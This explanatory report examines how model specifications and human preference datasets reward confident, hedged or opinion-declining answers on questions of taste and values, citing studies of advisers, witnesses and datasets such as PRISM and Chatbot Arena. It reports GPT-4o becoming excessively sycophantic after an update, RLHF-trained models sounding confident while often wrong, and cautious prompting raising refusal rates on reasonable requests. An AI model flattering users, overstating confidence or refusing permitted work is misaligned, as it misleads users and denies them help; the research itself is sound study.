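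The model has more freedom on questions of taste. One user asks what the point of the arcade game *Asteroids Deluxe* was, since it seems much the same as *Asteroids*. In the approved answer, the model mentions some clever changes and suggests that the game may just be more of a good thing. OpenAI rejects an encyclopedic answer to the same question as verbose. Another user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, which many people would treat as a personal choice. The approved answer gives the advantages of each and recommends neither. OpenAI objects that an answer favouring adoption has a moralising tone, which might alienate people with good reasons to use a breeder. A rater would have to decide which of these two examples a new question more closely resembled.

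For questions that have a right answer, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. A confident answer scores 4p on average, a hedged answer 2p + 1, and no answer 2. A confident answer is best if p is above one half and no answer is best if p is below it, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best whenever p is between one half and five sixths. OpenAI gives no such numbers, so a rater would have to judge how bad a confident error is.

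None of this applies directly to tea and coffee, because p would be the probability of being right. OpenAI's separate instruction for opinions is that when a user asks for a take, the model should present its response as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty". "I'd choose tea" follows this instruction, but "Perhaps tea is better, I'm not sure" doesn't. OpenAI also tells the model to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". But elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI states that the model has no personal opinions. A rater could reconcile these passages by treating a take as something the model composes on request, but another might mark down any answer that begins "I prefer".

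Users and developers can change some of these defaults. If a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it must say "No" when asked whether it supports the policy, and claiming to have no opinion breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style can adapt to context, but the default of objectivity can change only through an explicit instruction, so that the change of stance is visible. A rater who sees only the user's question and two answers therefore can't always tell which answer follows the rules.

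### Claude's constitution and other companies' rules

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance on politics. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people on opposing sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its view, Claude may politely decline while acknowledging that it has one. In OpenAI's sample answer on affirmative action, the model declines by stating that it has no opinion.

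Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people won't like it. Claude should also express only as much confidence as it has, and no less. Anthropic considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone, but Claude may still openly decline to give an opinion, or hedge when it is unsure.

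Claude's constitution has no rule about trivial matters of taste comparable to OpenAI's anchovy ice cream example. Its guidance on reticence is meant for contested questions, so Claude seems free to say which film it prefers. The honesty rules would still stop it from claiming that it had watched *Vertigo* at the cinema and enjoyed it.

In 2022, Google DeepMind set a stricter rule for Sparrow, a research chatbot, which was not to claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Raters judged whether its replies broke rules like this one. Under this rule, "I prefer tea" is a violation, but "Tea is better" might pass because the speaker doesn't claim a preference. A rule meant to stop a chatbot from posing as a person could therefore favour flat assertions over opinions stated as the chatbot's own. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) still used the Sparrow rules as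 Google's behaviour specification when they checked whether companies' models followed the companies' published rules.

Less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, in its training documents, instructed the staff who label data for its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These principles bar developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements and require models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

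### Which is better, tea or coffee?

Suppose a user asks this question and gives no other details. The table shows how a rater might assess five answers under NVIDIA's guidelines and under OpenAI's Model Spec. Neither company has published a ruling on the question.

| Answer | NVIDIA's guidelines | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea is better." | Answers the question, but leaves no room for doubt | States a matter of taste as if it were a fact |
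| "I'd pick tea, because it comes in so many varieties." | Answers the question and gives a reason, but expresses no uncertainty | Fits the rule on giving a take |
| "Perhaps tea, but I'm not sure." | Expresses uncertainty, which wins if the rater thinks the question has no definitive answer | Treats a matter of taste as an uncertain fact |
| "Coffee usually has more caffeine and tea is milder, so it depends what you want." | Clear and accurate, but a strict rater may complain that it doesn't choose | Acceptable, and similar to the answer about dogs |
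| "I don't take sides on drinks." | Doesn't answer the question | Suits a question about presidents better than casual chat |

The responses "I'd pick tea, because it comes in so many varieties" and "Perhaps tea, but I'm not sure" both choose tea, so under NVIDIA's guidelines they tie on following instructions. The rater then compares their correctness, and if the rater thinks the question has no definitive answer, the hedged response wins. It should win by more than "slightly", because NVIDIA reserved that option for equally correct responses. A rater using OpenAI's Model Spec should choose "I'd pick tea" instead. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to reward hedging from the NVIDIA rater and to penalise it from the OpenAI rater, even though both followed their instructions and might have the same taste in drinks.

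The NVIDIA rater could also read the rule about uncertainty as applying only to unsettled facts. The two answers would then tie on correctness too, and "I'd pick tea" would probably win on clarity because it gives a reason. So the label depends on how the rater reads one sentence in the guidelines.

Suppose two answers, "Tea is better" and "Coffee is better", differ only in stance. The NVIDIA rater has to call one of them slightly better and, with everything else equal, should choose the shorter, which is "Tea is better". Nothing in the Model Spec favours either drink. OpenAI does rule out changing a stance just to agree with the user, so the model shouldn't switch from tea to coffee only because the user mentioned loving coffee.

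### How the rules reach raters and AI judges

A published rule affects preference labels only if the people or models doing the labelling use it. OpenAI intended its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, partly as guidelines for data labellers. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation already used for RLHF. The company was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the document.

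By March 2026, OpenAI was using the Model Spec to guide training and evaluation. The company describes the document as an account of the behaviour it wants, written mainly for people, rather than a full record of its training methods or internal policies. It adds that different behaviours, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, often need different training techniques. OpenAI compared the explanations of a "Model Spec Ranker" with the reasoning of members of the public in a survey, so at least one of its AI systems ranks answers by these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow the document. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

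OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep their current instructions to human raters secret, apart from leaks. They also don't disclose the full prompts for the AI judges they use in training, or how much weight each company gives to human labels, AI labels and written rules. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI's raters ever see the line about presenting opinions as subjective, or whether Anthropic's raters get any guidance on taste.

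Giving an AI judge the exact text of a rule doesn't guarantee a consistent label either. Ahmed and colleagues gave judges individual rules, with examples of good and bad answers, and asked whether responses from 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, complied. Averaged across three judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its developer's rules 84% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the Sparrow rules 64% of the time. As judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 relatively harsh. They also found that a rule's precise wording could lead judges to fail responses that followed its intent.

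Labels collected without instructions can also work against a written rule. Ahmed and colleagues recount how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI attributed this partly to an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary ChatGPT users, who had been given no standard to apply.

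## Why people may prefer confident answers

Raters without a clear standard have to decide for themselves what makes an answer good, and how sure an answer sounds is one of the easiest things to notice. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Most experiments on it involve facts or forecasts, so they don't directly show how people judge opinions on subjective questions.

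Preferring confident answers is often sensible. Suppose people sound confident in 60% of the answers they get right and 30% of the answers they get wrong. If a listener initially gives a speaker a 50% chance of being right, a confident tone should raise that to 67%, and a hesitant tone should lower it to 36%. But this only works if speakers tend to sound surer when they are right, and an adviser who always sounds certain can exploit the preference.

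### Confident advisers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

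*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research from Stone's employer, Wake Forest University, adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident one.

The students also thought that the more confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, confidence affected how many correct predictions the students believed each adviser had made, even though they had seen the advisers' records.

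Some people seem to resist this preference. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is very certain. But in the third experiment of Price and Stone's earlier study, students who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. Enjoying thought isn't the same as being reflective, but the two results make it hard to predict which raters would be most drawn to confidence.

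### When confident people are wrong

Overconfidence can backfire once people discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, using two experiments with fictional witnesses. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

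MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's explanation is that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they learn otherwise. Once they can see how well calibrated a speaker is, they judge the speaker by that. But the students in Price and Stone's study had evidence about their advisers' accuracy and still preferred the overconfident one.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference came from how easily people could check the advice. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. When advisers had been right, the confident ones received a higher average credibility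 rating than the unconfident ones (4.00 versus 3.67). When advisers had been wrong, the confident ones received a lower rating (2.23 versus 2.84).

In a second study with 377 people, one group received no feedback and couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. This group rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unconfident ones at 3.20. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion by dividing how far participants moved towards the advice by how far they could have moved. The average was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unconfident ones. If someone first guessed 150 pounds and the adviser suggested 170, these averages correspond to final guesses of about 169 and 162.

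Another group of participants could buy feedback with tickets for a prize draw. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. So confidence made people less likely to check the advice, as well as more likely to follow it.

Raters who label model answers are usually in a similar position to these last two groups. They seldom find out whether an answer was right, and checking it takes time.

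### Which kinds of doubt people penalise

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that, for the most part, people do not dislike uncertainty in advice. Across 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecast. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

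People thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but", though not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who called one result "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, which is that participants didn't like it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

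In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around advisers' numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies they describe, people were at least slightly more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast in place of their own when it came with an interval.

One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "the home team has a 70% chance" describes the match. Lohre (2020) distinguishes between doubt from a lack of knowledge and doubt from chance, and suggests that this difference may determine whether someone can admit uncertainty without losing credibility. A speaker who gives odds can sound knowledgeable about an unpredictable event. The dislike of "probably" fits this explanation less well, since that word can also describe the match.

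These results suggest that a count of hedges should separate doubt about the speaker's own judgement from other uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but perhaps *Vertigo*" and "About 70% of people who like slow thrillers would prefer *Vertigo*" are both uncertain, but only the first expresses doubt about the speaker's own judgement. If raters treat films as they treat sports forecasts, we would expect them to mark down only the first. They would also have no reason, on these grounds, to mark down a balanced answer that clearly explains why people disagree. But Gaertig and Simmons studied forecasts that could later be checked against events, so their results may not apply to opinions about which film is better, which no later event can settle.

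### Assertive answers from language models

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) ran an early test of confident wording in model answers. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. To vary the tone, they added a hidden instruction to the prompt. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew a lot about the topic. Another asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two others asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction.

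Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality from 1 to 5, scored their assertiveness from 1 to 5, and checked them for errors. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 answers carefully themselves. The table leaves out the versions with simple or complex language.

| Hidden instruction | Assertiveness | Quality | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
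|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.83 | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 3.58 | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 3.73 | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where crowdworkers found the fewest. For every 100 assertive answers that the researchers would have marked as wrong, crowdworkers flagged about 9, compared with 57 for cautious answers. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone may have made checking seem unnecessary, as it did for the people who could buy feedback on their advisers.

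The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers checked 300 answers across all five versions, only about 60 from each, and they admit that their own judgements may be biased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is large enough that it is probably real.

Assertive answers scored only 0.09 points above the baseline for quality, while cautious answers scored 0.80 below it. This looks more like a penalty for exaggerated caution than a reward for extra confidence. The caution often changed what the answer said. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Cohere's Command model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark this answer down for its content alone. The cautious instruction also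 raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis.

Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which causes which. To score assertiveness, crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer may be persuasive because it is good.

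None of the three tasks asked for an opinion. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues counted giving opinions as an error, along with other ways a chatbot might act like a person. Such errors appeared in fewer than 1% of answers and had no measurable effect on quality scores, so the team dropped them from the experiment on tone. Refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other error. Declining to give an opinion might lower them too, though declining to take sides on abortion is quite different from refusing to summarise an article.

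Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on preferences makes models more assertive by comparing Command with Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Among answers of similar quality, Llama 2's were more assertive. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

The comparison is weak evidence because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, but the model did not generate new answers to be scored during that training. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using preference data, and can't show how either model would have answered without it. Command's answers do show that an answer can be good without being assertive, since they scored well without sounding especially confident.

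### Opinions constructed on the spot

Raters may not have stable preferences on subjective questions, including a stable preference for confident answers. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have known that many people answer political questions without having a settled view, and give different answers when asked again months later. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preference labels have the same problem. Some raters have no preference and answer because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

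In PRISM, participants score model answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a model's answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The model had answered that it had no strong opinion and that judging character takes careful thought. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this answer could seem suitably balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the rater had in mind.

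The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as constructed preferences. The first group included all the cases about greetings and other small talk, and the second included most of those about taste or values. But only 14 cases were about taste or values, and the classification depended on the researchers' judgement. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the numbers don't show how often raters contradict themselves.

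Their most striking figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random prompts

where the random prompts came from the same rater's other work. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored prompts on a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that their scores varied as much as if the theme made no difference. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, which decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others shifted the results in a particular direction.

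This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but it is less clear that inconsistency is the cause. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some close verdicts would change whichever half was removed, and removing raters at random would show how many. The measure may also class careful raters as inconsistent, because someone who distinguishes sharply between mild and severe prompts on the same theme will give more varied scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

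PluriHarms covers the harmfulness of prompts, and neither analysis tests confident wording. The researchers also accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging something abstract. Even so, the two scores for the Kanye West answer suggest how confidence could influence labels on subjective questions. A rater with no fixed view on whether "it depends" is a good answer to the hot dog question may judge the answer by its tone.

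Labels like these may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They object when the choice depends on things a model shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the answers or superficial wording. It is hard to tell whether confident wording is one of these things. It may be superficial in an answer to a factual question, but when people give an opinion, how firmly they hold it is part of what they communicate.

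### Does the heuristic carry over to taste?

People who want to know a stranger's weight lack information that an adviser might have. By contrast, someone who has watched both *Vertigo* and *Citizen Kane* already knows which they enjoyed more, so a model's certainty adds nothing. The calculation at the start of this section doesn't apply here, because it depends on how often confident speakers are right. Raters like this may care more about whether an answer agrees with their own view than about how sure it sounds.

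Raters who haven't seen the films may assume that someone who knows a lot about cinema can see merits they would miss, as Hume's wine tasters noticed the leather and iron. A confident verdict could then sound like expertise. This should happen more with questions about quality, where people sometimes defer to experts, than with questions like whether espresso is tasty.

Confidence should arguably win even more trust on matters of taste than on matters of fact. A confident witness loses credibility when evidence proves them wrong, but no evidence can prove an opinion about *Citizen Kane* wrong. A model could therefore assert such opinions for years without losing credibility in this way. The study by Sah and colleagues seems to support this, since participants who received no feedback trusted confident advisers whether or not the advice was accurate.

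But their task differed from a question of taste. The strangers in the photographs had true weights, and participants, who could win prizes for estimating them well, believed the adviser had seen more than they had. They had good reasons to want the adviser's knowledge but couldn't check it. A rater reading about hot dogs has no such reasons. The experiment shows how people respond to advice when they can't see its errors, so it is weaker evidence about how they respond when the advice may have no errors.

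Because a confident tone usually signals knowledge, people might favor it out of habit even when a question has no factual answer. This effect could be stronger for raters who are forming their preferences as they go. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

Raters could also prefer a definite answer because it helps them choose, rather than because it sounds knowledgeable. "I'd pick *Vertigo*" helps someone decide what to watch tonight without claiming special authority. If raters mainly want that help, an opinion worded as personal should do about as well as one stated as fact, but the factual wording may do better if they are responding to apparent knowledge. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that people find the impersonal wording more credible. On a matter of taste, though, impersonal wording could also come across as arrogant.

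An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying only how confidently the answer is worded, while keeping the recommended film, the reasons and the length the same. Some raters would have seen both films and others neither. If raters take confidence as a sign of knowledge, the wording should matter most to those who had seen neither. If it mattered equally to both groups, habit or a simple liking for definite answers would be a better explanation.

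## What human preference datasets reward on subjective questions

Public preference datasets hold hundreds of thousands of choices between answers. Raters didn't make these choices for a study of confidence, but researchers can use them to check whether the chosen answers sound more confident than the rejected ones.

### Hedges and strengtheners in early datasets

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues investigated why chatbots sounded so confident. In 2023 they gave nine models multiple-choice questions and asked them to explain their reasoning, state their certainty, or both. The models used strengtheners (expressions of certainty) in 20% of their answers and hedges in 14%, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models, which had only learned to predict text, used more hedges than strengtheners, while versions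 trained with RLHF favored strengtheners. The researchers therefore looked for a cause in the preference labels.

They searched four datasets that the OpenAssistant project had used to train an open reward model. Two came from OpenAI and covered web research and summaries, one was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and one was synthetic. Strengtheners such as "definitely" appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges such as "perhaps" in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. When compared directly, hedged texts won 8% less often than strengthened texts and 9% less often than plain texts, which contained neither kind of phrase. Plain texts also did slightly better than strengthened ones, so these raters mildly disliked hedges but had no particular liking for strengtheners.

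Raters who prefer plain texts to strengthened ones could still be rewarding flat assertions such as "*Vertigo* is the better film", because a plain statement can sound confident too. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

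The differences were much larger in the reward model's scores. When the researchers gave the model questions about capital cities with replies built from 30 common phrases, plain replies scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain reply should beat the strengthened one 96% of the time (a gap of 3.21), and the strengthened reply should beat the hedged one 94% of the time (a gap of 2.68).

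On a factual question, such as the name of a country's capital, a hedge suggests that the speaker doesn't know the answer. In a summary, a hedge may be a mistake if the original text was definite. The four datasets mix factual tasks with everything else, so researchers have to set the factual prompts aside to learn about taste and values.

### Letting a program find the differences

Counting phrases also misses answers that decline to give an opinion, which may contain no hedges. Movva and colleagues therefore used a program to find how the answers within each of seven datasets differed, then tested which differences predicted raters' choices. They first used an AI model to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, but kept prompts that were hard to classify. On factual prompts, raters may mostly reward correctness, which the method is unlikely to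 detect.

The next step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives the difference between them as numbers that a person can't interpret. To make the difference readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds the list of differences from just 32 quantities, called features. Only about four features can be active for any one pair, which tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable trait, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if answer A shows more of the trait and negative if answer B does.

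To name each feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values of that feature and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then read 300 new pairs and judged which answer fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description whose judgements best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even that match could have been due to chance. They kept about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset.

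Finally, they fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(α + β × D + γ × L)))

D is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature and 0 if answer B does, and L is the difference in length, in words. α, β and γ are fitted to the recorded choices. The win-rate effect is the average change in the predicted probability when D changes from 0 to 1 with L held fixed. The researchers had shuffled the order of the answers, so A and B are equally likely to win overall. An effect of −14% therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins 57%.

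Two results give some reason to trust the features. Raters for one dataset, Community Alignment, explained some of their choices in writing. An AI judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33% when the features were picked at random from the inactive ones. The features also predicted choices fairly well. On a standard measure of accuracy, their improvement over chance was on average 67% of a reward model's. The figure was 77% for PRISM but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the list is missing much of what HH-RLHF's raters cared about.

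### Doubt, caution and "it depends"

The table shows the effects that bear most directly on confidence and opinion.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate effect | Share of pairs that differ in this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | Frames things cautiously, with disclaimers or views attributed to others | −21% | 22% |
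| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8% | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1% | 12% |

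The HH-RLHF result may overstate how much raters dislike hedging, because the feature covers more than hedges. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they got similar features with different descriptions, including one for answers that deflect the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". Anthropic's raters were comparing replies from early models, which often failed to follow a conversation. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure what you mean" might be happy with "I'm not sure, but I'd lean towards *Vertigo*". The researchers warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when the raters may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

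Chatbot Arena is a public website where people write their own prompts, compare two models' answers and vote for one. Its users strongly disliked refusals (−31%), many of which were correct responses to sexual or otherwise unsafe requests. The cautious framing in the table probably overlaps with these cases. A narrower feature, the model describing itself as an AI without personal experiences or opinions, had an effect of −3%. That effect may be noise, because only seven of the 22 features that the researchers could describe were reliable predictors of votes on Chatbot Arena.

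Results from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, suggest why it matters to separate hedging from refusing. Its raters preferred definitive answers to ones that hedged or refused (+9%). But the effect of tentative language, compared with direct and assertive statements, was small and not negative (+3%).

People rather than models wrote the answers in the Reddit dataset. It pairs two comments on the same post, and the preferred comment must have at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Reddit voters like jokes (+3%) and slang (+7%), whereas HH-RLHF's raters dislike flippant jokes and PRISM's raters dislike an informal tone most. The +8% for unqualified answers may therefore partly reflect how people talk on Reddit.

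Community Alignment has the closest equivalent to the "it depends" answer in the hot dog example, and there it made almost no difference. Such an answer can still win, though. One rater preferred an answer in which an intermediate level of a language was enough for most jobs but an advanced level was preferable for senior ones. The rater liked the distinction and complained that another answer was "too strict". In an answer like this, the speaker explains what the outcome depends on without hedging their own judgement.

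A small average effect could also come from two groups of raters with opposite preferences. The researchers checked for this in Community Alignment by estimating how much each feature's effect varied from rater to rater. Raters differed most over format, with most preferring bulleted lists and an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs. "It depends" was not among the five features on which raters varied most, and its effect didn't differ significantly by country, age, gender, education or politics. Most of these raters probably didn't care much whether an answer said it depends on the person.

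### Opinions on controversial topics

PRISM is the most directly relevant dataset for contested questions because its organisers encouraged participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion. At each turn, participants could compare answers from up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21. Movva and colleagues used only the best-rated and worst-rated answers from each turn.

Answers that gave definitive opinions won about 46% of the time, and those that declined to give one won about 43%. Raters preferred a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language (+9%) and neutral discussion of religion (+9%). On abortion, they favoured substantive information (+11%). The researchers conclude that PRISM's raters want a model to engage with controversial subjects, but with the right amount of balance.

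The full list of PRISM features is more mixed than this suggests. Raters favoured a neutral, impersonal tone that avoided first-person opinions (+5%), yet disfavoured answers that avoided personal opinions and used a neutral, informational tone (−8%). These descriptions are nearly identical, so the underlying answers presumably differ in some way that GPT-5's short descriptions omit. Perhaps the second group includes more refusals. Answers that left out one side's arguments did no worse than others (0%), which weakens the idea that raters were rewarding balance itself. They may have wanted a calm, informative answer and not minded much whether it covered both sides.

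First-person opinions and experiences had an effect of +2%. If that is right, PRISM's raters objected less to a model having an opinion than to it being dogmatic, and a model might do better by presenting an opinion as its own than by asserting it flatly. But only 13 of PRISM's 23 features reliably predicted choices, and the first-person feature also includes stories about personal experience.

Definitive opinions had a modest effect (−8%) compared with brevity or informativeness. A reply consisting only of "yes" had an effect of −32%, although an unequivocal yes in general had an effect of +3%. The largest effect in PRISM was +44%, for an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, and such answers won 72% of the time.

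### Measuring confident wording

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 40 traits, such as making confident statements. For each pair of answers, an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which one showed more of a trait or found that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared the judge's picks with the raters' choices.

They call the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer the trait's relevance. To measure agreement with raters they used a version of kappa in which chance agreement is fixed at one half:

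κ = 2 × (share of relevant pairs won by the answer with more of the trait) − 1

strength = κ × relevance

Strength runs from −1 to 1. On Chatbot Arena, confident statements had a strength of 0.10 and a relevance of 0.43. Dividing strength by relevance gives a kappa of about 0.23, so the more confident answer won about 62% of the pairs that differed in confidence. The bracketed percentages in the table are win shares calculated from kappa in the same way.

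| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | +0.10 (62%) | +0.10 (61%) | +0.06 (65%) |
| Acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | −0.01 (48%) | +0.01 (53%) |
| Has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 (17%) | −0.06 (41%) | 0.00 (49%) |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 (13%) | −0.05 (34%) | +0.01 (59%) |
| Is more verbose | +0.16 (58%) | +0.26 (64%) | +0.34 (68%) |

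Confident wording has its highest win share in MultiPref but its lowest strength, because the answers differed in confidence in only 22% of pairs. Strength is a better guide to how much of a dataset rewards a trait, while win share is a better guide to how much raters favour the trait when the answers differ in it.

Confident answers did better in all three datasets, but admitting uncertainty clearly hurt only on Chatbot Arena. In PRISM, where the conversations are about values, it had almost no penalty. Raters may favour answers that sound sure without objecting to admissions of uncertainty. A model can do both by stating plainly what people disagree about and then adding that it can't settle the matter.

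However, confidence is one of the hardest traits on the list to judge. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. When both thought the answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with an average of 88% across the ten traits they tested. The result also depends on the AI judge. In a check on 1,000 expert-labelled MultiPref pairs with GPT-4o mini as the judge, confident statements had a strength of +0.21, more than three times the figure in the table, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

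### Experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge

MultiPref can show whether the effect depends on who labels the answers. It combines prompts from earlier datasets, including Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with newly generated answers. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of about 10,000 pairs of answers.

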